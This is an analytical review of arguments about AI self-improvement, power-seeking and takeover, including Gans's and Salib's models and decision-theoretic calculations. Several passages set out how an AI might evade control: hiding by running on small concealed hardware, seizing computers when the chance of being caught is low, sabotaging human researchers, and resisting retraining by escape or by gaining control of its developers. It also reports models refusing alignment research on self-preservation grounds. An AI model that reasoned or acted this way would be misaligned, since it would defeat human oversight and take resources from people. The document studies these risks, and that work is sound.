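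Yudkowsky treats the AI as an investor that puts its resources wherever the return is highest, and that may steal poorly defended computers if its preferences and circumstances make theft worthwhile. This is Omohundro's balancing rule with theft included as an option. Once the AI has found the easy software improvements, hacking may become a better use of its time. Self-improvement would then have delayed taking resources, not replaced it, and the AI would be far more capable when it started. Yudkowsky notes that a rapid rise to great power could be good or bad depending on the AI's goals.

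### Improving in secret first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more recent account in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that an AI might have to make do with fixed hardware for a while and expect it to become smarter on that hardware by adjusting its code or rebuilding itself, but they don't expect it to limit itself to these improvements.

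One reason is that the AI would probably have many goals. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that it cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. It might be possible to satisfy many of these completely, such as settling one conjecture. But if even one is open-ended, the AI will still have a use for more resources after it has satisfied all the others. An argument that self-improvement will remove an agent's need for power therefore has to cover all of the agent's goals, including any its designers don't know about.

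The other reason is competition. People who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might claim a share of the resources or even destroy the first. An AI that wanted to prevent this would have to act before the second was built, which might be before it was ready. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a coalition of AIs would have the same motive, since members that had agreed how to divide the world would not want to divide it again with newcomers.

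Greater efficiency would help an AI escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might compress its code until it could run on small machines where nobody would think to look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. People can control present AI systems partly because they need large, visible data centres. A system that had learned to run on less hardware would be harder to find and switch off, even if it had not yet acquired any outside resources.

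They present this as an exercise in imagining the AI's position, and it is not evidence that any system would behave this way. They say the AI would prefer faster plans "all else equal" and more direct control "if possible", but they don't show how it would weigh these preferences against the risk of getting caught. An AI that expected people to notice its preparations might do better to bargain with them, especially early on, when it still depended on them for electricity.

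### Taking whatever pays for itself

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove when an agent would take resources from a place it has no other interest in. Their model divides the universe into regions, one of which might be the part where people live. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate amount for each region,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes that region's term in the sum. At each step it divides its resources among the regions, which determines what it can do in each, and it follows a plan that leads to the highest total.

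A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions that may tie up resources for a time but returns them all and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u. Then all the agent's best plans take resources from region i. A plan that takes none gets at most u from the other regions, and region i contributes the same utility whatever the agent does there, so a plan that takes the resources is better.

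An agent that cares a little about a region may still take its resources. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the state of region i could make to the agent's utility. If the resources from region i are worth more than Δuᵢ elsewhere, every best plan takes them. For example, suppose that using a meadow's resources elsewhere would raise an agent's utility from 10 to 16, and that the state of the meadow can change its utility by at most 5. The agent will use the meadow, because the gain of 6 is larger than any possible loss.

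Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a reason to doubt that a capable AI would go around people instead of subduing them. They point out that better resources elsewhere don't protect the Earth, because an agent can take both. The Earth is safe only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields, which they think is unlikely. The average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living things. They expect an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would, and an agent with a decisive strategic advantage might gain far more by force.

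However, the theorem shows only that the agent will take some resources from the region, not that it will leave the region uninhabitable. An AI that rented roofs for its solar panels would also be taking resources. The more alarming conclusion comes from a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or spent. The agent can get one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which leaves the bit permanently spent, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region to which it is indifferent. People who lived there and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

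The Bit Universe leaves out inward improvement, because changing a bit always takes one unit of energy. Suppose the indifferent region has 100 bits and the other regions contain 300 zeros. The agent burns all 100 bits and could use more. If it discovered how to change six bits with one unit of energy, it would need to burn only 50 bits to change all 300 zeros, and it would have no use for the other 50. As with the prover's conjectures, this depends on the number of zeros being limited.

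The theorem has a similar limit. Better thinking can raise u, the amount the agent can achieve without outside resources. Once the agent can meet its goals completely on its own, no plan is worth more than u and the theorem no longer applies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that even then, if there is a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with the agent's other plans, at least one of its best plans includes taking it. So an indifferent agent may still take from others when it needs nothing. They acknowledge that their model handles intelligence enhancement only crudely, because it treats the agent as separate from its environment.

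### Why a purely intellectual goal isn't safe

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) uses Minsky's theorem prover to explain how an AI with a purely intellectual goal can still come into conflict with people. If the AI's objective is to maximise the probability of proving a conjecture, it compares plans by that probability alone. Leaving people a computer that they use for their own purposes lowers the probability slightly, because that computer isn't searching for the proof. The AI therefore has a reason to take it, even if it bears them no ill will. It may correctly predict that they would object, but their objection matters to its choice only if it affects the search.

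Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that such an AI would also see people as a threat to its goal, because it would recognise that they don't want it to use their resources. It might at first seek only their computers, but later try to control their actions as well.

Better thinking can weaken this motive by making extra computers less useful, or strengthen it by making them safer to seize. Suppose the prover has a 1% chance of failing with its own computers, and that seizing everyone else's would make success certain unless people caught it and switched it off. If the chance of getting caught is one in a thousand, it should seize them, because that lowers its chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%. If a better algorithm first cuts its chance of failure to 0.01%, it should leave them alone, because seizing them would make failure ten times as likely. But if it has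 also become so good at hacking that its chance of getting caught is one in a million, it should seize them.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had observed that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over their surroundings. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what a human is to a mouse. He also argued that running faster only saves time, because a machine given ten times as long can do anything that a machine ten times faster can do.

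The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their earlier papers, published a reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which concentrates on how much time a machine could save. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour. That speed would matter a great deal in a conflict, because the AI's opponents would not get the extra time that Davis allows the slower machine.

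But gaining power takes more than thinking. MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might limit the AI more than its speed of thought, and people would find it easier to monitor. Speed would therefore help most with tasks such as writing software or finding security flaws, and less with those that depend on construction, experiments or waiting for people to reply. MIRI also argues that the routes to superintelligence have little in common with the differences between animals' brains. This weakens Davis's comparison with elephants and mice, but equally weakens any comparison between a superintelligence and the rise of humans.

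A participant in the reading group raised a different doubt. Human power has grown enormously over the past 20,000 years because people accumulated knowledge and passed it on, not because they became more intelligent. This is only partly reassuring, since an AI could copy knowledge far more easily than we can. But people acquired much of that knowledge by farming, building and experimenting, so a very intelligent agent with little access to the world might remain weak for some time.

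Davis would limit such access by having conventional, well-understood programs control things like the power grid and nuclear weapons. He also proposed that any AI with a tendency towards self-preservation should have an off switch it can't block. Muehlhauser and Bostrom are sceptical of confinement, since it sets human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. They add that if one team has built and confined a superhuman AI, others are probably close behind and may be less careful. Davis's precautions could keep a particular AI weak, but they don't prevent domination by other AIs unless everyone adopts them.

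### What rationality alone predicts

Even if an AI could dominate people, it would need a reason to do so. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and his colleagues argued mathematically that optimal agents tend to seek power, which they defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three-in-four chance that it prefers to stay on. The argument counts the outcomes an agent could reach and doesn't assume human-like ambition. However, it applies to agents that act optimally, and Turner and his colleagues left extending it to trained systems for later work.

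In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked which choices would be rational for it. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires and making choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources or enhancing cognition. His result therefore counts as much against the assumption that an agent would improve itself as against the assumption that it would seek power.

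Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to make it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to spend time enhancing its mind first. Gallow also answers the objection that acquiring useful things would have very minor downsides for a superintelligence. He argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the downsides without knowing the agent's desires.

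This answer is right about some of an agent's reasons not to acquire things. An agent that hates to harm people won't hate it less as it becomes more intelligent. But often the main reason is that acquiring something takes time and materials that the agent could have used for something else, and better technology can reduce the amount needed, whatever the agent wants. Bostrom's self-reproducing probe takes little of either. Gallow also acknowledges that the bias towards having more choices later can overlap with resource-seeking in particular decisions.

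In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) goes further, arguing that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens human survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position in between. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not help much in predicting what an agent will do.

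But options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose an agent can take over either a shipping company or a chain of observatories. Each would let it do things the other would not, so which it prefers depends on what it wants. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other instrumental goal that is useful for most final goals can rank every pair of options an agent might face.

Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome could choose its favourite, so no other option could be better for it, whatever its goal. Something similar holds for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. If each agent's best possible outcome has a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0, a 90% chance of being able to choose any outcome is worth at least 0.9 to every agent, and an agent would turn it down only for something at least as good. Turner reports a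 related result for a wide range of decision-making procedures: the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible settings that lead an agent to seek it.

This makes domination easier to predict than smaller acquisitions, but only for agents with a realistic chance of achieving it. The prediction also depends on what they could expect otherwise. A prover that was 99.99% sure of settling its only conjecture would turn down the 90% chance of absolute power, but one that wanted as many proofs as possible would accept it if having the whole Earth at its disposal let it produce a thousand times as many.

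## The view that an AI would hold back from building something stronger

The two views so far assume that an agent can improve itself and keep control of the result. But people worry about powerful AI largely because they might lose control of what they build, and an AI about to build something more capable than itself would have the same reason to worry. If it held back, the cycle of self-improvement and growing power would stop at the first step.

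The economist Joshua Gans circulated a formal version of this argument in 2017. In the revised paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), he considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and asks when it would take everything people own and what might stop it.

### When buying strength pays

Gans borrows the "jungle economy" model from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. In it, agents get things by force instead of trade, and each agent can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak can't join forces. Economists' other models of conflict usually assume that fighting uses up resources and has an uncertain outcome. In Gans's model, people's strengths run from 0 to 1, a person of strength s owns f(s) units of resources, and X is the total that people own.

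Proposition 1 concerns an AI that is already stronger than every person. If it could still use one more unit of resources after taking all X units, then in the only equilibrium it owns everything. An AI that wanted less than X would leave the rest, so a satiable goal protects people even in the jungle.

Gans then lets the AI invest θ units of resources in its production technology, after which it can use r(θ) units in total. Each extra unit invested adds less than the one before, and the AI does best where r′(θ) = 1. If r(θ) = 20√θ, for example, it invests 100 units, can use 200 and has 100 left for paperclips. Most of this is inward improvement, since the AI is learning how to make paperclips from more kinds of material. But in Gans's model, better production gives the AI a use for everything. An AI that can use only metal, for instance, has no reason to take a forest until it learns to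 use wood.

The AI can also invest in strength, at a cost of c(y) for strength y. Write F(y) for the resources owned by everyone weaker than y. The AI then chooses y to maximise what it has left after paying:

F(y) − c(y).

Proposition 2 gives conditions under which it goes all the way to y = 1. It is enough that f(s) > c′(s) at every level, so that each further bit of strength brings in more than it costs. (Gans also offers a second condition, that f′(s) ≤ c″(s) everywhere and f(1) > c′(1), but this implies the first.)

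Suppose f(s) = 100 for everyone, so that the people below strength y own 100y units between them. If strength y costs 40y², each increase in strength gains the AI more than it costs, all the way to y = 1. The AI takes all 100 units, spends 40 and has 60 left. If strength y costs 100y² instead, further increases stop being worthwhile at y = 0.5. The AI takes 50 units from the weaker half, spends 25 and has 25 left. It leaves the stronger half alone because the strength to rob everyone would cost all 100 units.

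The AI also needs resources to gain strength. It starts with none, so it must first take from the weak to gain enough strength to take from the strong, and the first bit of strength must require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually assume the AI gets its first resources through persuasion or trade. If reaching strength y took 10 + 30y² units of resources, total conquest would still leave the AI with 60 units, but it could never begin unless somebody gave it the first 10.

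Gans treats the cost of strength as fixed. If better thinking lowered it from 100y² to 40y², an AI that had chosen to rob half the population would rob all of it.

### Why the paperclip maker refuses

Up to this point the AI has bought strength as one might buy a tool. Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI would really get it:

- **A1:** an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals.
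- **A2:** becoming more powerful requires capabilities for accumulating power, which, given A1, means a specialist AI whose goal is power.

A1 rests on the old economic idea that dividing mental work among specialists gets it done better. For example, a paperclip-making AI could build one AI to research how to turn wood into something useful and another to demolish buildings for their metal.

Under A1 and A2, the paperclip maker faces the same decision as a person considering whether to switch on an AI. By Gans's definition, an agent that switches on an AI has a *control problem* if their interests differ, the AI wants more than all agents no stronger than its creator own in total, and the AI will be stronger than its creator. The creator then loses everything it has.

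According to Proposition 3, no AI will switch on a power-seeking specialist unless it is one itself. Suppose the paperclip maker can make 1,000 paperclips from the wire its owner supplies. The paperclip maker has no strength of its own, so any specialist that gained power would soon be stronger. The specialist wants only more power, so it would take the wire and use it to gain power. The paperclip maker would then have no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off.

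The AI will still employ research specialists. In Gans's model, these specialists don't accumulate power, so the AI can withhold resources from them, and they won't switch on a power-seeker for the same reason the AI won't. The AI therefore keeps improving itself but gets its materials only by trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't leave people worse off. If he is right, an AI could give up domination even if it cared about no one and still had uses for what others own.

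### If either assumption fails

Without A1, the AI can raise its own strength, so there is no second agent with different interests. Proposition 2 then applies again, and the AI takes everything whenever each step yields at least as much as it uses. Gans accepts this. He says he can't settle in this paper whether an AI that reprogrammed itself could bind its later self to its original goals, and he recommends that researchers work on that problem.

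Without A2, the AI can become stronger without creating anything that seeks power. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable does this. AI in Context made a video version of the story, and its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote a passage in which Sable experiments with versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but too damaged to disobey, including one that specialises in biomedicine. A specialist like this could design a pathogen without wanting anything for itself, and Sable would become stronger.

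A2 also requires skill at research to be separate from skill at gaining power, which is doubtful. An AI might learn hacking, persuasion and engineering for honest work, but it could also use any of them to take things. If a research specialist might become dangerous in this way, the paperclip maker has a reason not to switch it on either. The paperclip maker would then hold back from much of its inward improvement as well as from gaining power.

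Gans also considers the objection that the paperclip maker might write a better contract than people can. It could give the specialist the goal of collecting resources, handing them over and then stopping. Gans replies that the specialist, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, could never be sure it had finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it was needed.

However, the reply shows only that the two would disagree about some of the resources. Proposition 3 holds only if the paperclip maker ends up worse off than before. If the specialist conquered the Earth, kept 90% of it as insurance and handed over the rest, the paperclip maker would still have far more than its owner's wire, so it would switch the specialist on.

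### Fear of one's own successor

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks Gans's assumptions are contestable and argues without them that an AI would hold back from building something stronger. He starts from the usual case for fearing AI: a very capable system can have any goal, most goals give it reasons to seek resources and protect itself, and *alignment*, or making a system's goals match its maker's, is hard. These points also apply when the maker is an AI.

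The simplest case is an AI that builds a separate successor. If an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, the stronger AI may dismantle the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the successor the same goal doesn't necessarily prevent conflict. If the goal is "make as many paperclips as *I* can", the successor aims to make the paperclips itself, and the two compete for wire. Salib expects goals to refer to the agent this way because developers have to reward a system for what it does itself, not for what anyone in the world does.

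An AI could instead retrain itself. Salib thinks this is dangerous too, because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that correlated with reward in training but isn't what its developers were rewarding. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

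A paperclip maker might likewise have learned to value bending metal into clips, because that was how it earned its rewards. If it retrained itself for higher output, the new version might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The factory would produce more paperclips, but nobody would bend metal, which is what the present AI values. It can't easily prevent this by copying its real goal into the new version, because training has spread that goal across billions of parameters that neither it nor anyone else can read.

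The argument is strongest for improvements that change what the AI has learned, but many inward improvements don't change that. The theorem prover, for example, could use its shortcut without retraining, and an agent can add to its notes, tools and knowledge of the world. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they would also bring smaller gains. However, Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, describes a system that raised its score on a coding test from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model.

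Salib also considers faster hardware relatively safe for the AI's goals, although he suspects that a mind running much faster might come to want different things. If he is right, an AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to prefer getting more computers, and so more external power, to redesigning its mind.

### Why the order of abilities matters

An AI will hold back only if it understands the danger and can't yet remove it. Salib therefore distinguishes three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. Whether the AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires them.

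| First | Second | Third | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Recognise risk | Align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve | Align | Recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise risk | Improve | Align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise risk | Align | Improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
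| Align | Recognise risk | Improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align | Improve | Recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The fourth order seems no safer than the fifth, because in both the AI can already align a successor by the time it learns to make one.

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should arrive before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in AI research. Alignment is harder still, because few of the many ways to build a capable system give it the goals its maker intended. Among people, too, most can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment.

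He adds that if alignment came first, that would be because it was easy, so people would probably solve it soon too. But alignment might be easy for an AI even if it is hard for us, because an AI could test changes on thousands of copies of itself and might have a goal much simpler than human values. Once an AI had solved the problem for itself, its successors would share its goals, which might be terrible for people.

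### A pause that has not come

Salib predicts from the third order that progress will plateau for a while when AIs reach roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any say. They would recognise the risk and decline to improve until they had solved alignment, which would give humans a fighting chance of solving it first.

No plateau had appeared by November 2026. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that, as of May 2026, the AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the production systems of its developer, Anthropic, up from low single digits before February 2025. In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*,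 points out that METR attached substantial uncertainty to this figure, and that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Also in November, OpenAI rated one of its models "High" for self-improvement for the first time, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

This doesn't refute Salib, because he predicted what AIs would choose, and people still make most of the choices. Business Standard notes that no AI can yet build its successor without significant human involvement. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but Huxiu reports that only 11.9% of code submissions involve very little human interaction. Salib excluded from his argument tools that people use to improve AI, and he warned that people could waste the pause by pushing ahead with AI development themselves.

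The record so far counts against one step in Salib's argument. He observed that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already explain why an AI should fear a stronger one. Models that can explain this have since helped to build their successors. They seem not to treat the risk as a reason to stop, perhaps because they have no strong goals of their own that a successor could threaten. The first ability in his argument therefore has to include caring about the risk as well as understanding it, and there is no obvious reason why AIs would come to care before they become skilled at AI research.

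There is slight evidence of reluctance. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Some tasks were to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and sometimes that model was the one acting as the assistant. The team found no sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help, often because the research would reduce models' autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. This is what we would expect if Salib is right, though a model could also have learned to refuse such work as improper. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model that wanted to sabotage the work might do so only where it was sure nobody would notice.

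### Holding back together

Even if every AI would rather not build a successor, each might still build one for fear that another would do it first. Salib compares this to a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if they can count on everyone else. He thinks AIs might be able to assure one another more easily than people can. They could show one another their code, an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do, and at first there would be very few of them.

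But a pact that covers nearly everyone may not be enough. In a discussion of *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), one participant imagined 100 AIs, 99 of which refuse to build a successor that wouldn't serve their goals. The last one builds it anyway, because it doesn't care or has misjudged the risk. The same participant noted that an AI agent told to speed up code will usually do so without asking whether somebody will use the code to train a competitor.

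People are the most likely exceptions, since they would keep building stronger AIs whatever the existing AIs had agreed. Salib suggests that the AIs might therefore stop them by corrupting their data, putting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results that lead nowhere. This could, he says, save humanity from destroying itself, but the AIs would also be dominating people. So an AI that refused to build anything stronger than itself could have a motive to seize power that a more reckless AI would lack.

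### What a risky improvement is worth

An AI might reply to Salib that it can change a little at a time, test each change and keep a backup. Salib answered that a version whose goals had shifted wouldn't want to go back, because it would want to keep its new goals. The AI could avoid this by leaving the old version in charge while it tested the new one, but it would still need tests that a clever successor couldn't fool. Small risks also add up. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 steps is about 37%.

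An AI could also try to solve alignment before building something stronger. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that if developers ran 10,000 copies of excellent researchers at ten times human speed, the copies could do more alignment research in months than the whole field has done so far. They could begin by aligning a system slightly more capable than themselves, a problem much like the one people face now. The essay is about trustworthy AIs, but an AI with quite different goals could use the same method to align stronger systems with those goals, and Salib's pause might then be short.

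Business Standard describes early work of this kind, in which Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the assigned problem in 800 cumulative hours. A self-improving AI would need to answer much the same question about its successor, but one successful experiment does not establish a general method.

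An AI that can't remove the risk may still decide to take it. Suppose it expects to achieve v as it is, and V if it improves and keeps its goals, which has probability p. If a successor with other goals would achieve nothing it values, it should go ahead only if

pV > v, or p > v/V.

An AI that only wants to settle one conjecture, and already has a 99% chance of doing so, has very little to gain from an improvement. It should refuse any that has less than a 99% chance of preserving its goals. An AI that wants to find as many proofs as possible, and would find a thousand times as many after the improvement, should accept even if that chance is only slightly above 0.1%. The risk of changed goals therefore mainly deters agents with limited goals, which have the least reason to dominate anyone.

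An ambitious agent may still prefer to wait before building something stronger. Its chance of keeping its goals might be 50% today and 90% after ten years of alignment research. If the delay itself does it no harm, it should wait as long as the chance of something stopping it in the meantime is below about 44%. If that chance is higher, it should build now. Salib himself mentions one such threat, which is that people tend to stop running an AI once they have a better one.

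The risk also affects the choice between inward improvement and external power. Suppose a redesign would triple what an AI can achieve but has only a 50% chance of preserving its goals, so on average it is worth 1.5 times what the AI has now. Stealing computers would double what the AI can achieve, with a 10% chance that people catch it and switch it off, so on average that is worth 1.8 times. Judged by its own goals, the AI should steal the computers, but it should choose the redesign if it were certain to keep those goals. The fear of creating a successor can therefore lead an AI to take things from others instead of improving itself.

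Sable, the fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes roughly this choice. In SuperSummary's account of the book, Sable gets hold of 2,000 processors and tries to improve itself, but finds that further training would alter its goals and that it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it breaks into its developer's systems and replaces a smaller model due for release with one of its own design, whose copies then quietly gather resources. KvmanThinking argues the same point, that an AI clever enough to improve itself without changing its goals would probably be clever enough to take over the world without improving itself.

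Josh Snider, who replied to the post, agreed but thought this offered people little protection, because if an AI can improve AI, developers will use it to do that, whatever it prefers. An AI that valued its present goals and expected its developers to retrain it could not keep those goals merely by declining to improve itself. It would have to persuade the developers, escape from them or gain control over them before the retraining began.

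## Whether better thinking makes outside resources more or less valuable

The theorem prover's shortcut made extra computers useless for settling one conjecture but more valuable for proving as many conjectures as possible. Most agents probably fall between these extremes. Better thinking can help them choose among their options and produce more from their resources. Both effects change the value of further resources, though not always in the same direction.

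### When a thought is worth having

Thinking takes time and energy, so an agent can think too much as well as too little. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the loss from the time and energy the computation uses. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the agent should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then take the action that looks best.

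Suppose an agent can choose one of two options, each equally likely to pay any amount from 0 to 1, and finding out what an option pays costs 0.02. If the first pays 0.9, the second has a one-in-ten chance of paying more, and would then pay only 0.05 more on average. Checking the second would therefore gain the agent an average of 0.005, less than the 0.02 it costs. If the first pays 0.5, checking the second would gain an average of 0.125, so the agent should check.

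An agent that chooses its computations this way can manage with less hardware. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the idea to Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions, though both evaluated positions the same way. Better thinking replaced computer time here, as one would expect with a limited task like winning a game.

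Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a limit on how much an agent should think. If every computation costs c, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most

(value of perfect information) / c,

where the value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do if it knew in advance what every option would pay. For the prover that stopped after three checks of its proof, perfect information could add at most 0.001 to its chance of success, and each check was as bad as losing a millionth, so the limit is 1,000 checks on average. The limit is loose, but it holds however the checks work, as long as each has a fixed cost.

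The limit also suggests that gaining external power can give an agent more reason to think. If an agent controls ten times as much and every payoff is ten times as large, perfect information is worth ten times as much to it. If it also has faster computers that halve c, the limit doubles.

### Why free information never hurts

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by having free information. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

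Suppose the prover has time to search for either a proof of a conjecture or a counterexample, but not both, and that it succeeds if it picks the right search. If the conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, the prover has a 50% chance of success. A test that takes none of this time and is right 80% of the time raises that chance to 80%. But if the conjecture is already 90% likely to be true, even a negative result leaves it 69% likely. The prover would search for a proof whatever the test showed, so its chance of success stays at 90% with or without the test.

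The proof is short. Let v(j, k) be the probability of test result k, multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that result. An agent that acts without the test has to pick one action for all the results and gets

maxⱼ Σₖ v(j, k).

An agent that sees the result first can pick the best action for each and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ v(j, k).

The second can't be smaller, because the informed agent can always do what it would have done without the test.

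The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem assumes, among other things, that getting the information doesn't change the situation. He cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Knowledge can also change what other people do, so a bank clerk may be safer from robbers if she doesn't know the combination of the safe.

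The result also depends on the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. The first box holds a million dollars only if a fairly reliable predictor expected the player to take it alone. Skyrms considers a player who judges actions by what they are evidence for, and who may look into the first box before choosing. This player would refuse to look, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the first is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 60%.

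Skyrms shows that the theorem covers pure thought as well as experiments. An agent that works through a problem with no new observations can expect to benefit, provided that it regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning and expects to act well on what it learns. These conditions exclude some kinds of self-improvement. Salib's paperclip maker expects retraining to change what it values, so it has no guarantee that the retrained version's decisions will better serve its present goals.

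### Choosing from more options

Better thinking helps an agent choose among the options it already has, and external power gives it more options. An agent that chooses well can't be made worse off by gaining either one without giving anything up, but this doesn't settle how having one changes the value of the other.

Suppose there are n options whose payoffs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can't tell them apart gets 1/2 on average, however many there are. An agent that knows every payoff takes the best and gets n/(n + 1) on average. Knowledge is therefore worth

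n/(n + 1) − 1/2,

which comes to 1/6 with two options and 0.4 with nine. Going from two options to nine adds nothing for the ignorant agent, but raises the informed agent's average from 2/3 to 0.9. Knowledge and power are complements here, and an agent that learned to judge its options would for the first time have a reason to want more of them. That reason soon weakens, since a tenth option would add less than 0.01.

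This result depends on the new options being as uncertain as the old ones. Suppose instead that power adds one option known to pay 0.8. The ignorant agent with two uncertain options now gets 0.8 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.3. The informed agent takes the sure option only when both of the others are worse, so its average rises from 0.67 to 0.84, a gain of 0.17. In this case knowledge and power are substitutes, because having one makes the other less valuable. For example, a traveller with a helicopter has less need of a map of the mountain paths.

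Better thinking often makes force less valuable. An army lets a negotiator impose roughly the terms they prefer, but a negotiator who understands what the other side wants can look for an agreement that suits both. The better they are at finding such agreements, the less they gain from being able to impose terms. Better thinking makes money and computers more valuable, because these open up many possible projects of uncertain value, and an agent that can tell which are worthwhile has more use for them.

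### Getting more from each resource

Thinking can also raise output. Suppose an agent has R units of resources, gets A units of output from each and values its total output at u(AR). One more unit of resources is then worth about

A · u′(AR),

where u′ is the marginal value of output. A rise in A has opposite effects on this. The extra unit produces more, but the agent already has more output, so it may care less about the addition. Differentiating with respect to A gives the balance between them:

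u′(AR) · (1 − γ), where γ = −AR · u″(AR) / u′(AR).

If output rises by 1%, its marginal value falls by about γ%. Better thinking makes resources more valuable when γ is below 1 and less valuable when γ is above 1. The table shows what happens if A rises from 1 to 4 while R stays at 1.

| Value of output x | γ | Marginal value of resources at A = 1 | At A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| √x | ½ | 0.5 | 1 |
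| log x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/x | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

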